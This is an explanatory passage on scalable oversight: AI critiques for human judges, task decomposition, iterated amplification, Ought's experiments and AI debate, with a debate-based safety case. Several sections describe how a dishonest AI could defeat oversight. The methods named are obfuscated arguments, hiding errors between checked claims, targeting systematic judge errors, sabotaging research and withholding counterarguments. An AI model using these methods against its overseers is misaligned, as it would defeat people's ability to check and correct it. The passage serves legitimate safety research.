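The pattern was less regular when the same people judged AI work. The models were the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. The table gives the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

| Test and model | Unaided | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
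|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The first step, from answering unaided to judging AI answers, helped most. Much of that gain came from the AI answers themselves, which were more accurate than people's own, but people usually improved on the work they were judging. Critiques of the AI answers made people more accurate still in three of the four settings, but the next level lowered accuracy in the same three, by 1.6 to 4.7 points. These drops are small enough to be noise, but they give no reason to expect that adding levels will keep making the judge's work easier.

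The experiment also left out questions that the model always answered correctly or always answered wrongly. The model's critiques are least likely to help on the questions it always gets wrong. When models judged their own work and were given two wrong answers, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 found the right answer 14% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 1% of the time. Even when one of the two answers was right, they succeeded only 42% and 56% of the time. Both models are small and old by current standards. But adding levels of critique can only help if someone at a higher level catches what everyone below has missed.

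### When the critic reports nothing

A confirmed flaw proves that an answer is wrong. Marro and colleagues point out that when the critic reports no flaw, the judge learns only that the answer survived the critic's scrutiny. How reassuring this is depends on how often the critic reports real flaws, which the judge can't tell from the lack of a report. Suppose that 20% of answers are flawed and the critic never invents a flaw. If it reports 90% of real flaws, an answer with no reported flaw has a 2.4% chance of being flawed. If it reports half of them, the chance is 11%, and if it reports none, the chance is still 20%.

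A judge could guard against this by continuing to look for flaws herself, but being given a critique seems to discourage it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted problems. Those who started from a GPT-4 review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the parts of the program it mentioned. They found a larger number of minor problems than developers working alone, but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

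The effect of looking less can be put in a formula. Let r be the chance that the critic reports a given flaw, c the chance that the judge confirms a reported flaw, and u the chance that she finds an unreported one. She then catches the flaw with probability

rc + (1 − r)u.

Suppose c = 0.9 and she finds 30% of flaws when working alone. If she keeps looking just as hard, she catches 78% of flaws when r is 0.8, 54% when r is 0.4, and 30% when r is zero. Her catch rate declines gradually and never falls below what she achieves alone. If she instead relies on the critic and finds only 10% of the flaws it leaves out, she catches 74%, 42% and 10%. She would then do better without the critic whenever it reports fewer than a quarter of the flaws.

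The reporting rate is likely to fall as work gets harder. *RealCritic* (2025) gave models wrong solutions to identify and correct. The models succeeded up to about 85% of the time on school-level problems but less than 20% on olympiad mathematics. Current models would do much better on the same problems, and correcting a solution takes more than finding its flaw, but a critic still has to improve as the work gets harder. A critic may also have particular trouble with its own mistakes. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested reasoning about audio recordings and found that most models, including some of the best critics, judged their own reasoning less accurately than that of other models.

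Averaged over all flaws, the method gets worse gradually, but it fails completely for any kind of flaw the critic never reports. An assisted judge who no longer looks for that flaw will approve answers that contain it, and training will make such answers more common without any visible warning. It is easier to notice when judges have trouble confirming flaws, because judges who cannot tell real bugs from invented ones will often disagree with each other, unless the same persuasive critique misleads them all.

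Developers can plant flaws to estimate how many the critic reports, but planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. McAleese and colleagues trained models to recognise code with planted bugs, and found that small models struggled but larger ones did better. A capable enough critic might therefore report planted flaws more reliably than natural ones, which would make the estimate too high.

Marro and colleagues, who use critiques to rank models on mathematics problems, add a rule that makes flaws harder to conceal. A critic may object that an answer leaves out steps or is too obscure to check in the time available, and if the objection holds, the answer counts as a failure. This works only if a critic raises the objection. A panel of models also rules on each objection, and people see only the cases on which the panel disagrees, so they never see a mistake that all the models share. Debate,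 which later sections describe, instead gives the critic an incentive to find the flaw.

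## Breaking a task into pieces a person can check

A critique points the judge to one possible flaw, but she still has to judge the whole answer. *Decomposition* reduces how much she has to take in at once. It splits a question into smaller questions whose answers together settle it, then splits those until she can judge each piece directly. A *leaf claim* is a claim at the bottom of the resulting tree.

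A city choosing between two designs for a transit system has to judge which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost depends on construction, maintenance and disruption, and an estimate of construction costs can start from what similar projects cost elsewhere. Someone who could not compare the two designs as a whole may still be able to check what those projects cost.

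### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the transit example to explain *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer alone.

In each round, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, and she uses their replies to answer the original question. The model is then trained to predict her answer. At first the model answers at random, so it can only learn to answer questions she can answer alone. Then she can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which it learns to answer without her. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines replies, and it produces the training answers in her place.

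One of the test tasks resembles predicting repeated shuffles of 64 cards. The model sees where a single shuffle moves each card, and has to work out where a given card will be after, say, 40 identical shuffles. This is split into two questions for a helper: where the card will be after 20 shuffles, and where a card in that position will be after 20 more. Each question is split in half the same way until it involves only a single shuffle, which can be looked up.

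On five tasks of this kind, the models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. A simple program, rather than a person, did the decomposing. Training used this program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues point out that these tasks cannot show whether people can decompose interesting real problems.

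In this version of the method, a person works from answers to parts of the task instead of judging a finished answer. Those answers must combine in a way that lets the person do better than the model alone. This can work even when judging is no easier than doing. For example, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is as hard as adding them, but the addition splits into columns that a child can do.

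### Recursive reward modelling

The method Leike and colleagues propose depends on judging being easier than doing. A user first trains an agent on a task she can judge unaided. That agent then helps her judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps her judge a third, and so on. The critiques described in the previous section are one form of this help.

Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Judging each attempt would mean reading a whole novel. Instead, helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train the helpers by judging their work.

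Recursive reward modelling requires judging to be easier than doing at every level, and the helper's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task being judged. If assessing the plot were as hard as writing the novel, the user would need a second helper to train the first, and the chain might never reach a task she could judge without help.

The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the ending follows from the plot, for instance, training gives the novelist no reason to write one that does. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for aspects it leaves out. The researchers leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones at the next level.

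### How errors add up

If a conclusion needs n leaf claims to be right, and a judge is right about each with probability p, independently of the others, she is right about all of them with probability

pⁿ.

If errors are independent, 95% accuracy on each of 20 claims gives a 36% chance of getting them all right, and 99% accuracy gives an 82% chance. With 200 claims, 99% accuracy on each gives only a 13% chance.

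Having several people judge each claim and taking a majority vote makes errors much less likely. The table gives the probability of being right about all 20 claims, assuming the judges err independently.

| Accuracy on each claim | One judge | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 57% | 84% |
| 95% | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Most of these mistakes lead the overseer to reject good work. Suppose an answer passes only if a single judge accepts all 20 of its claims, and she judges each claim correctly 95% of the time. A correct answer passes 36% of the time. An answer with one false claim passes about 2% of the time, because she has to miss that claim and accept the other 19.

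An argument can also include redundancy. If two separate ten-claim arguments support the same conclusion, the judge is right about every claim in at least one of them 84% of the time, compared with 36% if the conclusion depends on all 20 claims. But if she accepts a conclusion whenever either argument passes, a wrong conclusion has two chances to be accepted. A later section describes a method that spot-checks redundant claims.

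Voting does not correct systematic errors. If every judge is wrong about the same 2% of leaf claims, the chance that a set of 20 contains none of them is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, and more votes cannot raise overall accuracy above that. Training a system against these judges can lower accuracy further.

### Summaries of whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest early test of decomposition with human feedback. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels that the judges had not read. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and usually needed two more rounds to reach a summary of the whole book. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, as context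 for the story so far.

People trained the model on one step at a time. They either wrote a summary of the text for that step or chose between two of the model's summaries. To collect the same kind of data on whole books, people would have had to read them, and each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much.

The project also compared judging with writing more fairly than the earlier work on Reddit posts, because the same paid people did both. Comparing summaries of a single passage was about three times as fast as writing them. On such passages, training a six-billion-parameter model on 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training it on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture worked significantly better than written summaries alone.

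The results for whole books were weaker. Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training, and had two people read each book, write their own summaries and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Human summaries sometimes got these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse. Training on every level of the tree worked no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them.

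Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, as expected if errors add up. The judging method made this worse because people compared each summary only with the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from the level below could get full marks. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let people consult the book, but the models of the time could not take in enough text to do the same.

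Some mistakes began when the model summarized individual passages without seeing the rest of the chapter. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Other information disappeared as summaries were combined. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a growing resentment may show only in details too small for any chapter summary to include. The finished summaries often read like lists of events.

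### Judges who see only a fragment

The research non-profit Ought tested decomposition with people in place of models. Each participant worked on part of a problem without seeing the rest, because Ought wanted to find out whether many small contributions could replace one person's understanding of the whole. Ought (2018) built two web apps, Mosaic for splitting questions into subquestions and Relay for seeing how people divided up work when they did not have to use that structure.

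Some pieces of a task are easy to pass on. The LessWrong post *solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment in which people worked on problems in ten-minute turns. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could program in ten minutes without understanding the full problem.

Ought at first had participants complete tasks by splitting them up. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, so the team switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers experts had already given. It hoped judging answers would be easier than producing them, as it is with sudoku.

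In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts had honestly answered a question about a music review. The experts had read the review, but the judge could read no more than 650 characters. She could ask up to six questions, and each one created a new task in which another judge had to decide between the experts' replies. The experts could lie about anything except the text of the review.

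Ought had not got this to work reliably by late 2019. Participants did not develop good strategies just by playing, and avoidable mistakes were common enough that several people had to do each subtask. The trees also grew too large again. One ran for more than two months and used 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people without reaching an answer. The team then had the experts follow only one branch of the tree, as debate also does.

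The next experiment, Ought (2020), was smaller and produced clearer numbers. Experts made true or false claims about film reviews and supported each one with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim and the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

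With the most favourable settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. The arithmetic predicts this pattern of rejecting many good answers and accepting few bad ones, although the trees averaged only about four steps. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, to keep false acceptances low. Overall accuracy was 69% with these settings, and 55% and 59% with two others.

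The judges' errors were partly systematic. On average, they rated most steps as more likely true than false, even when the claims were false. They also often overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none showed that the politics excited him, and in fact he was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges accepted the step, and the rebutting expert could not point out the gap because he could only use quotations.

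### Tests with current models

In two studies from 2026, models split questions into parts and people help answer them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divide each question into about nine subtasks and answer them. People without special expertise supplied an answer for the subtasks where the model's stated confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. The model then combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

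The results depended heavily on the task. On the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for questions about long passages, 18 points for the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and 10 points for facts they could look up. It did not change on three tests of detecting deception, and it fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Only 122 questions remained for this comparison, so a few answers could account for any of these figures.

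After the failure on deception, Xu and colleagues looked at how the model had split the questions. People were supposed to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening. None covered whether the system was being deceptive, so answering them all correctly would not have helped. Leike and colleagues had warned about this kind of incomplete division of the evaluation.

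*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with Google's Gemini on 3,957 questions. Gemini filled in the subtasks it was confident about, and people could correct its answers. Majority answers from three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, they were right only 21.8% of the time with help, compared with 36.2% without. People with help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans by AI agents, 84.9% compared with 89.7% for people without help. The study did not randomise who got help, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

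In one of the datasets, a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had answered 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing a model's work in smaller pieces. As with the AI fact-checker in the previous section, they tended to adopt its mistakes. Neither study trained a model on the resulting judgments, and both used only lay judges, so they don't show how well decomposition would work with experts.

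### Work that does not divide

Wu and colleagues raise the more basic objection that decomposition assumes people can complete the parts of a task separately. The quality of some work lies in how the parts fit together. One film review in Ought's experiment has a paragraph about a woman's bad luck, from a traffic jam to a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole praises the film, but no single sentence says much about the film's quality, so no short quotation could show a judge what the reviewer thought.

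Tacit expertise causes a similar problem. An experienced editor may see that a chapter doesn't work before she can say why, and she can't write a subquestion about something she can't put into words.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reply that the decomposition only has to help a little, and doesn't have to be efficient or natural. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one, their joint answer is still worth learning from. The trained model learns to predict the final answer, and may do so by considering the problem as a whole rather than in pieces. Christiano and colleagues also note that organisations often do much better than individuals despite politics and conflicting interests, which copies of a model trained only to answer questions would not have.

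This is a good reply to the complaint that decomposition wastes effort, but it is less convincing when the subtasks leave something out. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, splitting up the questions helped with some subjects but not with deception. Further rounds of training could not add a consideration that never appears in any subtask. Organisations also usually have someone who reads the whole report before it goes out, whereas in Ought's design only the experts did.

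Better ways of dividing the work might help. Ought expected larger trees to convey more of a text's nuance, and Wu and colleagues suggest letting the model learn how to divide a book instead of cutting it at fixed lengths, though they doubt this would solve every case. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) leaves the task whole and divides the supervision by field of expertise. Each expert rules out an answer she knows is wrong, even if she can't identify the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition. This only helps if some expert can recognise each wrong answer.

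Bowkis and colleagues describe AI safety research as full of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. They propose the same approach for this research, checking subtasks and passing the judgments upward, but they say it is unclear whether any existing method of this kind works on such tasks.

### When only the leaf claims can be judged

Suppose people can still judge every leaf claim, but models do all the splitting and combining because people can no longer follow it. Checking the leaf claims then shows only that they are true, and, as with the film banned in China, true claims may not support the conclusion. A system trained on approval of the leaf claims can learn to put its mistakes in the steps between them. Every check would then pass even though the conclusion was wrong, so the method would fail outright.

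To prevent it, someone has to judge those steps too. In iterated amplification, a person needs to understand how to combine a few answers at a time, even if she can't follow the whole argument. In recursive reward modelling, she can train helpers to assess the steps, as long as assessing a step is simpler than the task it is part of. Both methods can therefore handle a large capability gap if the person, or a helper she has trained, can judge each step.

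If the leaf claims also become hard and the judges' errors are random, overall accuracy falls much faster than accuracy on each claim. With 20 claims, a drop from 99% to 90% on each lowers overall accuracy from 82% to 12%. This is steeper than graceful degradation, but the overseer can see it because judges disagree and almost nothing passes. She can recover some of the loss by collecting more votes, though the number needed rises quickly. If judges are right 60% of the time, reaching 99% accuracy on each claim takes about 130 votes. More votes do not help if the judges share a tendency to accept plausible claims, as Ought's did.

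## Debate between AI systems: what the theory assumes

Decomposition requires someone to judge every leaf claim and every step that combines them. In *debate*, two AI systems argue about an answer and narrow their disagreement until a judge can settle it by judging one leaf claim.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses, and reinforcement learning makes winning play more likely. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, so each improves along with its opponent. They may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. After training, the model can answer questions without debating them.

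Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

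A complete comparison would be a huge tree of every argument, reply and reply to a reply. A debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but she can count the score at the end. If both players are strong, the result is also evidence about the moves they didn't play, because the loser would have played a better move if there had been one.

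### What ideal debaters can settle

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debate can settle a large question by following a single path. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. She also has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and her two figures have to add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and, after ten splits, whether the one remaining number is prime. Doubling the range adds one more split, so 100 splits are enough for a range of 2^100 numbers, which no computer could test one by one.

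They prove that this works for every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) The judge only needs to be able to make quick checks. With a single system to propose answers, such a judge can settle problems like sudoku, where a correct answer is easy to check. With a reply from a second system, the judge can settle questions of the form

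∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice wins if there is a statement x she can make about the question q such that, for every reply y Bob could give, the judge H sides with her. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every", and a debate with enough exchanges covers every problem in PSPACE, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The judge also has to read very little. In the version studied by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If the computation has s logical steps, each combining two bits, the judge reads at most

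log₂(s) + 3

bits. For a computation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. Twenty of them show which step Bob named, and the other three are that step's result and its two inputs.

A single untrusted system can also prove anything in PSPACE to a quick judge, but the standard method requires a complete mathematical description of the computation, so it fails if some steps require a person's judgment. The debate theorem still holds in that case, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives as the reason researchers added a second system.

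All these results assume that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime-counting debate, for instance, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. Irving and colleagues therefore offer the theorem as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### What has to be easier than what

Debate relies on a different assumption from the methods in earlier sections, which need judging to be easier than doing. Irving and colleagues state it as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It must be harder for one debater to build a false case than for the other to expose it in a way the judge can follow. The judge can be much less capable than both debaters, as long as she can reliably judge the last claim in the debate.

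Lying may be harder because a lie has to be consistent with everything else. Irving and colleagues give the example of a picture that only the debaters can see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and draws a small rectangle around what she says is the cat's green eye. Bob says the picture shows a dog on a lawn and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob has to invent another explanation. Eventually they disagree about one pixel, which Alice can reveal to the judge. When Irving and colleagues played this game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie. They acknowledge that someone could accept this and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. Experiments with human and AI judges, described in the next section, have had mixed results.

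The advantage also depends on the debaters being about equally capable, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using copies of one model helps. Chen and colleagues object that debate also assumes one debater is truthful, which may not be realistic. Irving and colleagues instead expect training to produce honesty, but it will only do so if lying loses debates. Even then, two honest debaters might get out of practice at exposing lies, so one could start lying again and win for a while.

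Judges can fail because they hold a false belief so firmly that no argument changes their minds, or because they have to decide a point they barely understand. Suppose Alice says that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is on page 1,729. The debate narrows to whether one statement follows from three others, and the judge doesn't know what half the words mean. The judge may still be able to check the logic. If Alice is wrong, she can't switch to another page, because she committed herself to where the *first* mistake was. But Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough at judging such disputes.

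Evidence that adds up from many sources is harder to debate. Suppose ten studies support a conclusion but all use the same flawed data. Each study may look reasonable alone, and a debate about one of them won't show that the ten together are little stronger evidence than one. One debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it, but Irving and colleagues are sure this works only when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may not work on the fuzzy research tasks mentioned earlier.

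### One claim instead of twenty

Debate handles a judge's random errors much better than full decomposition does, because in a debate she judges only one leaf claim. If she is right about each claim 95% of the time, the honest side wins 95% of the time. Under full decomposition she would have to judge all 20 claims correctly, and the chance of that is 36%.

Debate also makes the important claim easier to find. In iterated amplification, a person has to think of the right subquestions, whereas in debate the opposing system looks for the weak point. For example, if one debater, Alice, recommends a holiday destination and the judge can compare any two destinations, her opponent, Bob, only has to name a better one, however many possible destinations there are.

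Systematic errors can cancel out this advantage. Suppose all judges wrongly reject the same 2% of true leaf claims. A judge would be wrong 2% of the time about a true claim picked at random. But a dishonest opponent who knows the judges' weaknesses can choose which claim to dispute, so an honest argument with 20 claims has a 33% risk of a wrong verdict, the same as if the judge had checked every claim. With 200 claims, the risk is 98%. A dishonest debater can also base a false conclusion on a false claim that judges tend to accept.

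Geoffrey Irving proposes a partial remedy in the UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Bob may replace the judge's answers to a small fraction, ε, of all questions with his own. If ε is 1%, Alice wins only if her argument would hold up whichever 1% of the answers were wrong. An argument that relies on one unusual judgment would fail, while one with several independent supports might survive. The result again assumes unlimited computing power.

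This works only if judges are wrong about no more than 1% of questions, so it matters which questions are counted. If developers count the questions people normally meet, debaters can still steer the judge toward the 1% that judges get wrong. Developers can instead count the questions that come up in actual debates, but then they have to assume that judges are rarely wrong about those.

In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no answer key. He also suggests that a tiny fraction of all questions may include every question relevant to a particular debate. Irving replies that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. That would show how much protection they can add while the system still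 makes progress, but not how often the judges are wrong.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate can also fail with a perfect judge if neither debater knows which claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in *Debate update* (2020).

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime makes two claims:

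- It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
- It has no prime factor larger than X.

Both debaters know from the test that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't always tell which one. If it could, it could find a factor by repeatedly splitting the range. It has to guess, and its opponent then splits the chosen range again. With a 50% chance of guessing right each time, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chosen range still contains a particular factor after ten splits. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a true claim.

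Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would succeed in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof that the test works is much easier than finding a factor of the number. They are more worried about ordinary arguments. In debates between people about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they studied, though they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

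They also give a general recipe from logic. Suppose someone wants to defend a false conclusion, F. She picks a statement that nobody can check, for example that a certain very distant digit of pi is even, and makes two claims:

- The digit is even.
- If the digit is even, then F.

If the digit is even, the second claim is false, because F is false. If the digit is odd, the first claim is false. So exactly one of them is false, and nobody can tell which. She can split each claim again using another statement whose truth is unknown. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and checking one at random finds it less than 0.1% of the time. Claims about the digits of pi would look suspicious, so a skilled debater would choose claims that sound relevant to the question.

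The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can also be long. An expert may know the answer from experience but need dozens of small steps to justify it to a layperson. Two honest arguments about physics that Barnes and Christiano wrote out already had about 30 claims with less than half the tree complete. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf claim to side with the honest debater.

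Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for mistakes, or so well supported that it would take many mistakes to make it wrong. When the debaters have limited computing power, debate covers a much smaller class of problems than PSPACE, roughly those for which the debaters could write out a full proof for the judge to check. Barnes and Christiano expect the same difficulty in iterated amplification, where breaking a question down may produce subquestions the model can't answer.

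### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, works within this limit. Debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which ensures that an honest debater can always win with realistic computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short. For a large computer program, the debater would have to document how and why every part works.

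In a later design, *prover–estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out these steps:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the question into a few subclaims.
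3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice said, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses in the same way.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3, starting from Bob's estimate for it.
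5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the leaf claim is true, and her verdict replaces Bob's probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains in these rounds, and the stakes rise each round. Suppose he first gives a claim a probability of 80%, then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply 60%. If Alice said his first estimate was too high, she gains 0.2 times the stake. She also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is probably right.

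Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with four subclaims, and both sides know that exactly one is false but not which. In the original game, Bob would have to name the false one and would be right only a quarter of the time. Here he can say that each subclaim has a 75% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Whichever subclaim Alice challenges, his estimate is right on average, so she can't expect to gain by calling it too high or too low. Because he knows that one subclaim is false, he can also give her conclusion a probability of zero.

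Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees about Alice's reward over d rounds. If she answers honestly, she can expect at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

on almost every question, whatever Bob does. For any Alice, honest or not, there is also a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

(share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

An Alice who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most 80% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed, apart from the small amount η. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but in theory not vastly more.

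The guarantee for an honest Alice requires that she can answer every subclaim and that her argument is *stable*. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion of a stable argument changes with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If there are 12 studies, eight support it, and overturning any two of those removes the majority. If the two are picked at random, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needed all 12 studies to be right, overturning any one would defeat it, and ρ would be 12.

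An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, because the method can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so this kind of debate suits them poorly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check the mathematical parts of an argument instead. An earlier version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed it.

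The guarantees may also be hard to achieve. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 of the final round's stake. η must be even smaller for the limit on her dishonest reward to mean much, and the size of the Bob in the proof is proportional to 1/η². Each extra subclaim per round also makes him more than eight times as large, so Alice can use only a few. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody would have in a real debate, so it is not yet known whether ordinary training can find him.

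### What the safety case leaves to evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a report after perhaps 12 hours, and is then reset.

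The sketch, mostly by UK AISI researchers, depends on four claims: training has taught the system to debate well; a system that debates well gives mostly correct answers; continued training keeps it that way while people use it; and the few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim could fail if a model never tries some strategies that would earn high rewards. For instance, it might hide good counterarguments from people by never making them, so training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as continuing to train one debater while keeping the other fixed, but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

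For the second claim, the paper compares debate with an imaginary process where people judge every branch of the argument. That process would be too large to run, so debate has to reach the same answers by following one branch. The paper relies on theory, specifically prover–estimator debate, to prove that it does. It offers no evidence that real research questions are stable enough, and leaves that box in its diagram blank.

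Even the imaginary process might be wrong. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, may be hard to defend step by step. A dishonest debater might also use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only a leaf claim could miss this. Barnes and Christiano deal with this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and letting its opponent question the copy later, but prover–estimator debate has no such safeguard.

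Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgment to be one of the hardest assumptions to support, because they need evidence that systematic errors are rare. They propose trial debates in subjects like mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts, but acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. They also don't know how low the error rate has to be. The model that stands in for human judges also needs testing, since its judgments might not match theirs.

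The fourth claim restricts the argument to settings where a few bad actions can't cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error, including that the system chooses its errors to maximize their combined damage. Continued training can correct a system that makes a few harmful mistakes, but it comes too late if a single mistake can cause serious harm. They don't think anyone could make a strong safety argument from the sketch today.

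*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in industries such as defence, where developers consider possible hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism is only partly fair to this sketch, which includes plans for continued training during use and identifies missing evidence before anyone builds the system. But the sketch covers one kind of harm in one setting, and its argument about the research agent would need changes even to cover a version of the agent that only gives advice.

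### Gradual and abrupt failures

Debaters learn whatever wins, so training favours honesty on a given kind of question only if honest arguments beat the best available lie more than half the time. How quickly debate fails depends on what pushes the honest side's win rate below 50%.

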